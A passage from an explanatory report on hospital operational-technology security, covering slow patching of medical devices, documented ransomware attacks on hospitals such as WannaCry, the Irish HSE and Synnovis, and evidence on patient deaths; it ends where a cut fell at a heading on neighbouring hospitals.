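# Hospital operational technology security and AI-assisted cyberattack and defence

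## What is hospital operational technology, and why is it hard to secure?

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In a hospital, the term covers networked medical devices, such as infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners, and building systems, such as door locks, lifts and ventilation. Ordinary information technology (IT) stores and moves information, such as patient records, email, bills and staff accounts. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, lists medical devices separately from OT in *UPGRADE Questions and Answers*, its document for bidders on a hospital security programme. The wider sense is more useful for questions about patient safety, because pumps and ventilation fans both act on the physical world and are hard to update.

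### One patient's day

When a man arrives by ambulance with a suspected burst appendix, a clerk logs in to open his electronic record. An identity server checks the clerk's username and password, as it does for nearly every login in the building. A nurse takes blood. A laboratory analyser tests it and sends the results to the laboratory's software, which files them in the record. A CT scanner takes images of his abdomen and sends them, in a format called DICOM, to an archive where the radiologist and the surgeon can open them.

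A porter takes him up in a lift and through doors that unlock with a staff badge to the operating theatre. A building-management computer runs the fans that keep the air pressure in the theatre higher than in the corridor, so that unfiltered air does not drift in. After surgery, an infusion pump delivers his antibiotics and pain relief within dose limits that the pharmacy sends to the pump over the network. A bedside monitor sends his heart rhythm and blood pressure to a central station, where one nurse can watch many patients.

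Most medical devices keep working for a while if the network fails, but staff lose the links between them. A pump usually goes on infusing, and a scanner can usually still take a picture. However, surgeons cannot see the scan from the operating theatre, the laboratory has to phone its results through, and nobody can look up patients' drug allergies. A hospital can therefore be unable to treat patients safely even when all its scanners work.

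### What IT and OT share

IT and OT differ most clearly in how easily they can be changed. An IT department can restart an office computer overnight and few people will notice. With OT, engineers often have to test a change offline or arrange it with the supplier, updates may have to wait for planned maintenance, and in some settings even a restart is unacceptable, according to guidance from the US standards institute NIST relayed in the security company Xage's *ai powered cyber attacks are raising the stakes for critical infrastructure security*. OT systems also often run for more than 20 years.

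In daily use, operational technology is harder to separate from ordinary IT. A scanner's control desk is often an ordinary computer running specialist software, and the server that holds a pump's dose limits may sit in the same room as the email server. Different products can also rely on the same suppliers. FDA's *Cybersecurity*, a page from the US regulator of medical devices, describes flaws in bought-in software that affected many products at once, including a remote support program used in numerous devices from several makers. A break-in at a supplier can also spread to the hospitals that depend on it, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the "ransomware blast radius".

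Login practices also make hospitals harder to secure. Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift. Hospitals also give clinicians "break-glass" access, which lets them open a record first and have the access checked afterwards. Both practices make sense when a delay could kill a patient, but an intruder who gains control of a ward computer may find a good deal already accessible.

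Attackers therefore often reach the equipment through office computers. ARPA-H noted in its call for bids that hospital attacks typically begin with weaknesses in IT systems, according to Healthcare Brew's *a pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024). Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* describes a 2026 survey in which 41% of respondents had experienced a network intrusion that forced them to isolate devices. The attacker may not have reached those devices, but patients may lose the use of them either way.

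### Terms for attacks and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A patch is a software update that fixes one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when attackers first used it, so even a hospital that installs every patch on the day of release cannot patch it before attacks begin.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks systems or data so the attacker can demand payment. Many gangs also steal the data first and demand a second payment not to publish it. According to the American Hospital Association, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, far more than on any other critical infrastructure sector.

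Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the rest. A hospital might put its pumps on one segment and its office computers on another, and allow only necessary traffic between them. Segmentation is a compensating control, a protection that a hospital places around a device it cannot fix. Legacy devices need these controls most, because they are still in clinical use but can no longer reasonably be protected against current threats.

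An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so its developer cannot monitor what users do with it or cut off their access.

### How a fix reaches a device

Once a vulnerability becomes public, attackers can exploit it on each affected device until that device is patched, an interval that *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) identifies as their opportunity. An office computer may install the patch automatically overnight, but a patch for a medical device has to wait for the maker, the hospital's technicians and the clinicians using the machine.

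A patch has to come from the device's maker first, because the hospital does not have the source code and usually is not allowed to alter the device. The maker's engineers have to write the patch by hand for each type of embedded device (a device with a small built-in computer), a process that *AutoPatch* (2024) describes as slow and prone to error. They then have to show that the device still performs its medical function, because a faulty patch to an infusion pump could hurt a patient.

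How much regulation slows this step is disputed. Claroty, which sells security products to hospitals, reports in *team82 report explores vulnerabilities lingering on healthcare networks medical devices* that makers have said the long US certification process leaves them worried about breaking functions the regulator has already certified. Yet *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026) explains that FDA guidance lets a maker patch a vulnerability without fresh approval as long as the patch doesn't change the device's fundamental function. Approval is therefore a weaker reason for delay than it sounds, but makers must still test the patch and are liable if the testing misses something. Some problems also can't be fixed with software alone. In 2021 one maker found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware, and the FDA told hospitals to rely on temporary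 protections until replacements came.

Next the hospital has to find the device, which is harder than it sounds. The security company Forescout analysed more than two million devices at 45 health care organisations in 2024, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Report Concerning Cybersecurity Risks of Connected Medical Devices Published*. That is roughly 44,000 per organisation. Pumps move between wards and sit in cupboards. When the flaw is in a bought-in component, technicians cannot tell from the name on the casing whether a device contains it, and hospitals often lack that information. Each maker also has its own rules for patching. Claroty's *State of CPS Security Report* (2023) counted 360 programmes through which device makers certify patches. Some hospitals told Claroty that patching was often an expensive extra in their support contracts.

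Finally, clinicians have to release the device for an update, which means someone must take a pump off a patient or cancel a morning of scans, then check the machine before it goes back into use. According to a Siemens Healthineers announcement (Hodson, 2026), clinical staff put off updates because they fear disruption to their work, and many hospital security teams are too small to install all the updates they already have.

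The best measurements of patching delays come from servers rather than bedside devices. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state health agency and the American contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The agency wanted patches installed within four weeks of release. The researchers reviewed spreadsheets covering October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings. They excluded 43 of the 232 closed tasks, mostly as duplicates, incomplete or unrelated to patching. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) were late. That share probably overstates how often routine patches are late, because a few hundred entries cannot cover every monthly patch on 1,500 servers, and the spreadsheets look more like lists of problems than full logs.

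About 54% of the delays arose at installation, after staff had tested the patch. Poor coordination between teams, suppliers and hospitals was the most common reason for delay, accounting for about a quarter of the 417 instances the researchers found. Hospitals had to agree to each interruption and often hesitated. Some patches needed several restarts and did not fit into the usual four-hour window. When a temporary ban on changes moved one hospital's schedule, the contractor's staff noted that such moves took up 15 to 20 hours of their time a month.

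A shortage of patches didn't cause these problems, and writing patches faster would have left most of them in place. Patches are probably even harder to install on medical devices. The Australian teams could keep a service running on a backup server while they restarted the main one, but a hospital with a single MRI scanner has no backup.

### The 491-day figure

Discussions of the problem rely heavily on an average patching time of 491 days. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay by Miles Brundage for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives this as the time it takes to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. Officials have applied the number more broadly. Jim O'Neill, then US deputy health secretary, said in August 2025 that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, against 60 to 90 in most other industries, CyberScoop reported. Jen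 Roberts of ARPA-H gave it as the average time to patch software in the health sector, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Health sector software would include billing systems, which are not hospital equipment.

The citations for the 491-day figure trace back to one source, so they count as one piece of evidence. Brundage's only link for the hospital statistics goes to slides that ARPA-H prepared for a June 2024 briefing of prospective bidders, the earliest source that can be traced. By June 2026, the Siemens Healthineers announcement in Hodson, about a project that ARPA-H is funding, had repeated the figure and cited Brundage's essay for it.

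None of these accounts explains how ARPA-H measured it. They do not identify the hospitals sampled or the period covered, or specify whether the measurement starts when the flaw is discovered, when it is published or when the patch is released. They also do not explain how devices that never receive a patch are counted, although an average would be infinite if it included them and misleading if it did not.

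Such choices can change the answer several-fold. Cobalt, a company that runs authorised mock attacks, published two figures for health care in 2025. According to SecurityBrief UK, the median time to resolve a serious finding was 58 days, but health care organisations resolved only 57.4% of serious findings. The other figure is in the headline of Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025). The two are consistent if the 58 days cover only fixed flaws and the eight months cover all flaws, fixed or not. Neither figure is specific to medical devices. For devices in general, *AutoPatch* cites research that found it takes from about three months to more than a year to patch a vulnerability after its discovery.

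ARPA-H says on its programme page that health care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale", while attentive makers of consumer products need days or weeks. This looser claim is more reliable than the figure of 491 days, which is consistent with it but more precise than any public evidence supports. The 491-day figure should not serve as a baseline for judging whether hospitals are patching faster.

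### Why equipment outlives its software

Some devices will never get a patch. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, reports in *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) that medical devices last a long time and that makers and hospitals have no common timetable for supporting and replacing them. Protections that were adequate when a device was bought may not be adequate years later.

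For example, a manufacturer might start designing a scanner around an operating system that its developer will support for another ten years. Design, testing and approval take three years, and the manufacturer sells the model for six. A hospital that buys one at the end of that period will get only one more year of security updates, though the scanner may produce good images for another fifteen. In this way, a device can already be a legacy device when a hospital buys it, and MITRE notes that this does happen.

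Moving the scanner to a newer operating system is usually difficult. Its old computer may be too slow, the software that drives its moving parts may not run on the new system, and the manufacturer would have to retest the whole machine for a product it no longer sells. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a survey of medical imaging servers visible from the internet, found both recent and years-old vulnerable versions in use. The paper compares this pattern to other long-lived OT, where maintenance windows, hardware limits and the end of supplier support hinder patching.

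Claroty found that hospitals replace a device when its components fail, not when its security support ends. This is reasonable from a ward's point of view, because a working scanner with an old operating system can still be used to diagnose patients, and the money for a new one must come from elsewhere in the hospital. But it also benefits attackers. *A New Operating Model for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a brief covering all industries from the network equipment maker Cisco, reports that 40% of the vulnerabilities attackers targeted most in 2025 affected systems past the end of their support.

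The remaining option is to use compensating controls, the most important of which is segmentation. The hospital puts the old scanner on its own part of the network and lets it connect only to the image archive and perhaps to the maker's support line. The hospital then has to preserve this separation through every new device, building move and supplier request for remote access, and Healthcare Innovation reports that hospitals find segmentation difficult to maintain.

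## What has happened when hospitals were attacked?

In the best-documented attacks on hospitals, criminals locked ordinary computers, or staff disconnected them as a precaution. Clinical equipment that depended on those computers then became hard or impossible to use, although nobody had attacked it. In 2017, WannaCry also infected some clinical equipment directly.

### WannaCry in England, 2017

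WannaCry was ransomware that spread from computer to computer on its own. On 12 May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not its specific target.

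Only 34 of those trusts were locked out of infected devices, while the other 46 had not reported an infection. Some of the 46 had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because national advice came too late. Others relied on records or test results from an infected trust that had switched its systems off.

WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had released a patch for in March. NHS Digital, then the health service's IT body, had told trusts twice to install the patch but had no formal way to check whether they did. It told the auditors that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. Many people remember the attack instead as a failure of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (Lung, 2026) describes it that way. XP was a particular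 problem in medical equipment. Some MRI scanners had it built in, trusts could not update them, and the suppliers' support was often poor.

By 19 May, NHS England had identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of all such NHS equipment. That count understates how much equipment was out of use because it excludes machines that staff disconnected to protect them. The audit has no figure for those machines. Some trusts told the auditors that they could not send MRI results to clinicians in other parts of the hospital.

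Staff wrote notes on paper and shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Five trusts diverted ambulances. The usual figure of 19,494 cancelled appointments is mostly an estimate. NHS England counted 6,912 and worked out the rest from the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. The cancellations included at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer.

NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because NHS England relied on trusts to notice harm and report it through their normal channels.

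The WannaCry emergency lasted a week. It could easily have lasted longer, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the malware's code, which stopped it locking more devices. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls, whether or not they had patched their systems.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

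People directed the Irish attack by hand. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) is a review by the consultancy PwC for the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Over the next eight weeks the attackers took over administrators' accounts, broke into servers, copied data and moved into at least seven hospitals. The national health network had little segmentation to stop them.

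Several people saw signs of the intrusion in the last few days. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE's IT office on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team on 13 May. The HSE did not open an investigation, but one hospital and the Department of Health acted on what they saw and kept the attackers from locking their networks.

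The attackers set off the ransomware at one in the morning on 14 May. HSE managers told PwC that it encrypted 80% of their IT environment. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This shut the attackers out but also made the unencrypted systems unavailable. Hospitals lost access to patient records, laboratory software, the national imaging archive, email and networked phones at once.

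PwC found no evidence that the attackers had compromised medical devices directly, but the devices could not send or receive data while the IT was down. Laboratories could still analyse blood, but a nurse or doctor had to fill in a form by hand, and staff had to carry it to the laboratory, type it in and carry the result back. Loretta O'Grady of Dublin's newborn screening laboratory reported in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting* that her laboratory's information system also went down.

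Emergency care continued, but 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services. Staff also lost track of patients. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to find a patient who was due for surgery, but the patient had already had the operation.

On 20 May the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files, although the Irish government had refused to pay. The HSE had decrypted only about 47% of its servers by 14 June. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, it had decrypted them all and restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications. PwC judged that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and its continuity plans did not cover losing all its IT for weeks. *A resilient workforce*,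 a study of how staff responded, concluded that the efforts of staff already worn out by the pandemic made up for the systems' lack of resilience.

### Why radiotherapy stops

Radiotherapy is the clearest example of how equipment can become unusable without being attacked itself. Patients usually receive radiation in many small doses over several weeks. Before each dose, the treatment machine needs the patient's plan, which sets the shape and strength of the beams, and staff need to know how many doses the patient has already had. Both are normally stored in a database. Without this information, staff cannot aim the beam safely, even though the machine can still produce one.

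All five public radiotherapy centres in Ireland stopped treatment. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that radiotherapy departments commonly keep their plans and records only electronically. PwC reported that some patients who were mid-treatment needed new scans before they could continue, and that some hospitals used nearby private clinics for these scans. This option would have been more limited in a country with fewer private clinics.

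*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 systematic review, describes how the attack interrupted cancer treatment for five Irish patients. A gap in treatment gives tumour cells time to multiply, which lowers the chance of controlling the cancer. The review describes a higher risk for these patients but does not report that their outcomes were measurably worse. It also found that some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory when the software that held them went down, and a mistake could have led to a toxic overdose.

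How long treatment is delayed depends on which system is down. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes attacks on American radiotherapy departments. In one, staff restored the treatment database by the middle of the second day, and 20 patients resumed treatment. Fewer than ten others waited two weeks to start, because the software for planning new treatments was still down and staff had to build and test a temporary replacement.

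The same paper also describes an October 2020 attack that began when an employee opened a personal email from a legitimate organisation that hackers had compromised. The malware eventually encrypted more than 1,300 servers. IT staff quickly shut down all network access to protect the main site, but this also cut clinicians off from records, images, phones and the radiotherapy database.

### Hillel Yaffe, Israel, 2021

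On 13 October 2021, ransomware hit Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital that serves about 500,000 people and is 50 km from the nearest major referral hospital. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who work at the hospital, reports that the attackers encrypted most of its servers and blocked access to most of its computers. The hospital cut its own internet connection to limit the damage. Staff did not know who was on their wards or who had an appointment.

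The hospital stopped all non-urgent surgery until it was sure that the ventilators, intensive care monitors, operating theatres and heart catheterisation laboratory were undamaged. So an attack on IT can take equipment out of use simply because staff cannot tell at first whether the attackers have tampered with it.

The workarounds were mostly manual. Staff labelled blood tubes by hand, carried them to the laboratory and got results by phone. They photographed scans with smartphones so that radiologists could assess them. Two midwives checked each newborn's handwritten name tag. Doctors kept transfusions to a minimum because the blood bank had lost its record of patients' blood types and a labelling mistake could be fatal.

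As one workaround, the hospital gave staff laptops with mobile internet connections so they could look up patients' histories in Israel's national record-sharing system. The attack had not affected that system because it was outside the hospital's network.

Specialists built a new network and checked each restored database for malware before anyone used it. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the imaging archive in the second, the main patient records in the fourth, and email after eight weeks. Abbou and colleagues compared activity over those eight weeks with the same period in 2019, a year they chose to avoid the worst of the pandemic.

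| Weekly average | 2019 | 2021, after the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 | −16% |
| Operations | 243 | 143 | −41% |
| Outpatient scans and X-rays | 2,526 | 2,014 | −20% |
| Outpatient visits | 6,640 | 5,801 | −13% |
| Births | 86 | 79 | −9% |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 | +3% |

Surgery fell most and urgent heart procedures stayed steady, as one would expect when a hospital chooses what to postpone. Because the differences in births and outpatient visits were not statistically significant, the paper concludes that the attack did not reduce either. But each period covered only eight weeks, so the test could easily have missed a real fall, and the 13% drop in outpatient visits is sizeable.

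The paper also attributes most of the recovery in activity to the return of the records, laboratory and imaging systems. Those systems surely mattered, but the data cannot separate the effect of each one, because the hospital was relaxing its own restrictions over the same weeks and ambulance crews had earlier been taking patients elsewhere.

### Synnovis, London, 2024

On 3 June 2024, ransomware locked the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for several London hospitals and for family doctors. A criminal gang called Qilin claimed responsibility. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but the hospitals had lost their main source of blood test results. Laboratory staff switched to paper and could handle only a fraction of the usual tests, so doctors had to reserve tests for the most urgent patients.

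Transfusions were a particular problem, as they had been at Hillel Yaffe. Hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people. NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies blood to English hospitals, appealed for type O donors. Recovery took months, and the two worst-affected trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England.

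The Synnovis attack shows that a hospital cannot fully protect itself by securing its own network. Good segmentation at King's would have kept the ransomware out of its wards, but it would not have restored the blood testing that Synnovis provided.

### Deaths linked to attacks

Three deaths come up repeatedly in discussions of hospital cyberattacks. The evidence that the attack contributed is different in each.

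In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. The attackers addressed their ransom note to the university, which seems to have been their intended target, and they handed over a decryption key when police told them they had hit a hospital. Because the hospital had stopped accepting emergency patients, an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, to another hospital. This delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died.

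News outlets around the world reported this as the first death from ransomware. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* (Avery, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a study of 48 news articles, repeats the claim that the loss of the hospital's systems led to her death. But prosecutors in Cologne, who investigated the case as a possible negligent homicide, concluded in late 2020 that she was so ill that she would probably have died even without the delay. The case should therefore not count as a death caused by a cyberattack.

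In July 2019, a woman gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a ransomware attack. Her daughter was born with the umbilical cord around her neck, had severe brain damage, and died nine months later. In a lawsuit, the mother alleged that the attack had cut off the display at the nurses' station where staff would normally have seen the baby's heart rate. She argued that the doctor would have performed a caesarean section in time if staff had seen the warning signs. She also said the hospital had not told her about the attack, and that she would have gone elsewhere if it had.

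The hospital denied wrongdoing. The lawsuit was still in progress when Avery and colleagues wrote their review, so the link between the attack and the death is the mother's allegation, not a court's finding. The mechanism she described is plausible, though. The bedside monitor could still measure a heart rate, but fewer people could see it, which resembles what happened to devices in Ireland.

The Synnovis attack is the best-supported case of a cyberattack contributing to a patient's death. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption a year earlier. Safety investigators who reviewed the patient's care had identified several factors that contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Their finding does not show that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, and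 the hospital did not say publicly how much the delay contributed.

In the three cases, the alleged or confirmed problem was a longer ambulance journey, a missing display or a late result. None involved a machine that gave a harmful treatment. Harm of this kind is hard to prove for one patient, because very ill people also die when the computers are working. Estimates of the total therefore have to come from comparing large groups of patients.

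### Guadeloupe and small American hospitals, 2026

The attacks of late 2026 followed the same course, but investigators have established less about them.

Staff at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on the French Caribbean island, lost their computers and telephones on the evening of 21 November. Imaging also went down, according to a local radio report, RCI's *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque, une cellule de crise déclenchée* (2026). Doctors suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns, cancelled a day of chemotherapy and postponed some surgery. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued, and couriers carried paper between departments, according to Antoniuk's *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (2026).

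As of 25 November, ransomware was the suspected but not confirmed cause of the attack on the hospital. The attack had encrypted the hospital's databases, and France's cybersecurity agency said it appeared to involve ransomware, but managers said they had received no ransom demand. Investigators were looking into whether the attackers had got in through an IT supplier that hackers had reportedly compromised months earlier. The hospital was moving to a new building at the time, and its managers said stronger protections there made the disruption easier to handle. The hospital expected recovery to take several days but could not say when normal work would resume.

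In the United States, a cyberattack forced Community Medical Center, a 24-bed hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, to send critical patients elsewhere in October 2026. Its chief executive said the emergency room stayed open but staff had difficulty sending scans to radiologists, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). A small hospital that relies on outside radiologists can lose much of the benefit of a working scanner when its connection to them fails. Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri diverted some critical patients for the same reason during an IT disruption in August.

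The Nebraska hospital's chief executive confirmed that an intruder had damaged parts of the network. A local news outlet attributed the attack to Qilin, the gang in the Synnovis case, but DysruptionHub noted that nobody had independently confirmed this. The incident is therefore a confirmed cyberattack but not a confirmed ransomware attack. The hospital began replacing its computers and its whole network, and a larger health system in Lincoln helped supply the computers.

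Even less is certain about Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in New Hampshire. Its servers failed in November, and it diverted ambulances and cancelled major planned surgery. Topping (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, reports asking the hospital twice whether the outage was cyber-related, and the hospital replied that it was investigating the cause. The outage should not be counted as an attack until the hospital says more.

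Whatever its cause, the outage affected patients beyond Monadnock. Diverted ambulances brought more patients to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which kept accepting them but asked crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could. In rural areas, a diversion can mean a much longer journey than it did in Düsseldorf, which has a dense network of hospitals.

### Boston Scientific and other suppliers

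Boston Scientific makes pacemakers, stents and other devices. On 25 August 2026 it discovered an intrusion that caused a network outage and disrupted its manufacturing and shipping. The outage also affected some patients with new heart implants. Many such implants send data to the patient's clinic through a phone or a small communicator at home, so doctors can spot a dangerous heart rhythm without a visit.

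During this incident, patients who received a new implant could not connect it to the remote monitoring service. Boston Scientific said in its *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) that the implants themselves worked normally and that monitoring continued for patients who already had it, so early descriptions of the incident as an interruption of remote monitoring are too broad. New heart monitors could still record abnormal rhythms once staff had activated them, but a clinician had to read the recordings in person. According to the AHA, the company announced on 8 September that activations could resume, so the gap lasted about two weeks.

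There is no public evidence that the gap harmed anyone. It could have if a new patient had developed a dangerous heart rhythm at home and nobody had seen it until the next appointment. The hospital could have done little to fix the gap, because the fault was in Boston Scientific's systems and not in the implant or the hospital's network. The company said it had no evidence that the incident had put hospitals' networks at greater risk.

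Delayed deliveries affected a wider range of products. Boston Scientific had begun to resume shipping most of them by 3 September, but warned that the backlog would take time to clear. It later said it was unlikely to meet its financial forecast for the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026). A spokesperson declined to tell The Record whether the attack involved ransomware, so the attack belongs with the unconfirmed cases.

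Cyberattacks have also disrupted other suppliers. An earlier attack on Stryker, another large device maker, stopped its ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, MedTech Dive reported. Lung lists a 2024 ransomware attack on OneBlood, an American blood bank. A hospital can use paper charts when its own computers fail, but when a supplier can't deliver pacemakers or blood, it needs its own stock or a second supplier.

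## How much harm have attacks done to patients?

Ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or about one a month. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The estimate comes from an economics paper, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The paper offers the best evidence on deaths because it covers many attacks and compares the affected hospitals with hospitals that were working normally.

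The researchers could plausibly have found no deaths. Economists have often found that American hospitals overtreat patients, and that patients do no worse with less care. One earlier study found that death rates among acute heart patients did not rise when senior cardiologists were away at conferences. A hospital that loses its scanners for a week might likewise mostly skip unnecessary scans.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

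*Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* explains that nobody had documented the attacks systematically, so the researchers first had to build a list. Their database, THREAT, combines a security company's records, the breach reports that health care providers must file with the US health department, and news coverage of disrupted care. It contains 374 attacks on health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers then linked the list to Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals send the government for each patient.

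Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer Medicare patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by the same team (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), reports that ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. The drop in admissions was entirely in unplanned ones. This pattern differs from the one at Hillel Yaffe, where surgery fell most, and probably reflects how often American hospitals divert ambulances.

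Neprash and her colleagues compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients whom the same hospital had admitted and discharged in the previous five weeks. Neither the patients nor the hospital could have known the attack was coming, so it could not have affected who was admitted. Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack admits different patients.

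That comparison is skewed because people in hospital on any given day are sicker than average, since long stays are more likely to include that day. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it. Before they adjusted for age and illness, the gap in death rates was about 4.0 percentage points at the attacked hospitals and about 2.8 points at the comparison hospitals, which leaves about 1.2 points that the attack may explain.

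They did this with two sets of comparison hospitals. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but a different local market, so that patients diverted from the attacked hospital would not affect the result. The second was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. This second set matters because attackers do not choose hospitals at random. Attacked hospitals were larger than the matched ones and already had a slightly higher death rate in 2019 (3.1% against 2.7%). However, nothing the researchers measured in the week before an attack predicted its timing.

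Neprash and colleagues found that, after adjustment, the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to the matched hospitals and by 1.40 points relative to the hospitals attacked later. These are increases of 34% and 38% over the average death rate in each comparison. If about 3 of every 100 Medicare patients normally die in hospital, an increase of this size would raise that to about 4.

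The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The standard errors in the paper's appendix imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first comparison and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. In relative terms, the true increase could be as small as a tenth or as large as three-fifths. Leaving out the two largest attacks, which each hit several hospitals, lowered the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points. The first estimate then narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

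The percentages compare the extra deaths with the average death rate for all patients in the sample, but patients already in hospital when the attack began had a higher risk of dying even without an attack. Relative to their own risk, the increase would be less than a third. The absolute figure, a little over one extra death per 100 patients, does not depend on that comparison.

The systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reports the published paper's total of 69 to 76 deaths. That total is consistent with about 5,400 Medicare patients being in hospital when an attack began. Applying the confidence intervals to that number gives a range of about 20 to 120 deaths. The central estimate is roughly one death per hospital attack. Multiplying this rate by the FBI's 460 attacks on health care in 2025 would not give a valid death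 toll, because the FBI's count is not limited to hospitals.

McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This fits awkwardly with the working paper's other results, because a death in hospital would normally count towards that measure too. Some patients may already have been close to death and died in hospital instead of shortly after leaving it. The 30-day measure also includes many deaths unrelated to the attack, which could hide one extra death per 100 patients. The data do not show which explanation is right, so the estimate is of little use for working out how many years of life patients lost.

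### Older figures and studies that found no deaths

Other estimates from this research still circulate. The working paper put the increase in deaths at 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison hospitals, and the lower figure was only marginally significant. ThreatDown's *ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, a security company's blog post, quotes an early estimate of 42 to 67 deaths and an increase of 36 to 55%. Those percentages apply only to the 31 most severe attacks, for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. For attacks in general, the published figures should replace the older estimates.

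It is still plausible that severe attacks kill more people than the average attack. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way, so the overall average includes some attacks that barely affected patients.

Two studies found no increase in deaths. One of them, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019), found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. It counted only deaths in emergency departments, and the malware stopped spreading within a day, so it is a weak test of what happens when a hospital loses its systems for a month.

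The other study, which the systematic review describes, compared yearly figures at an American hospital for the number of patients, the severity of their injuries, length of stay and deaths. The year with a ransomware attack looked no different from the others. If the comparison used whole years, it could easily have missed an effect, because a one-third increase in deaths lasting a month would raise the annual total by only about 3%.

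### Neighbouring hospitals

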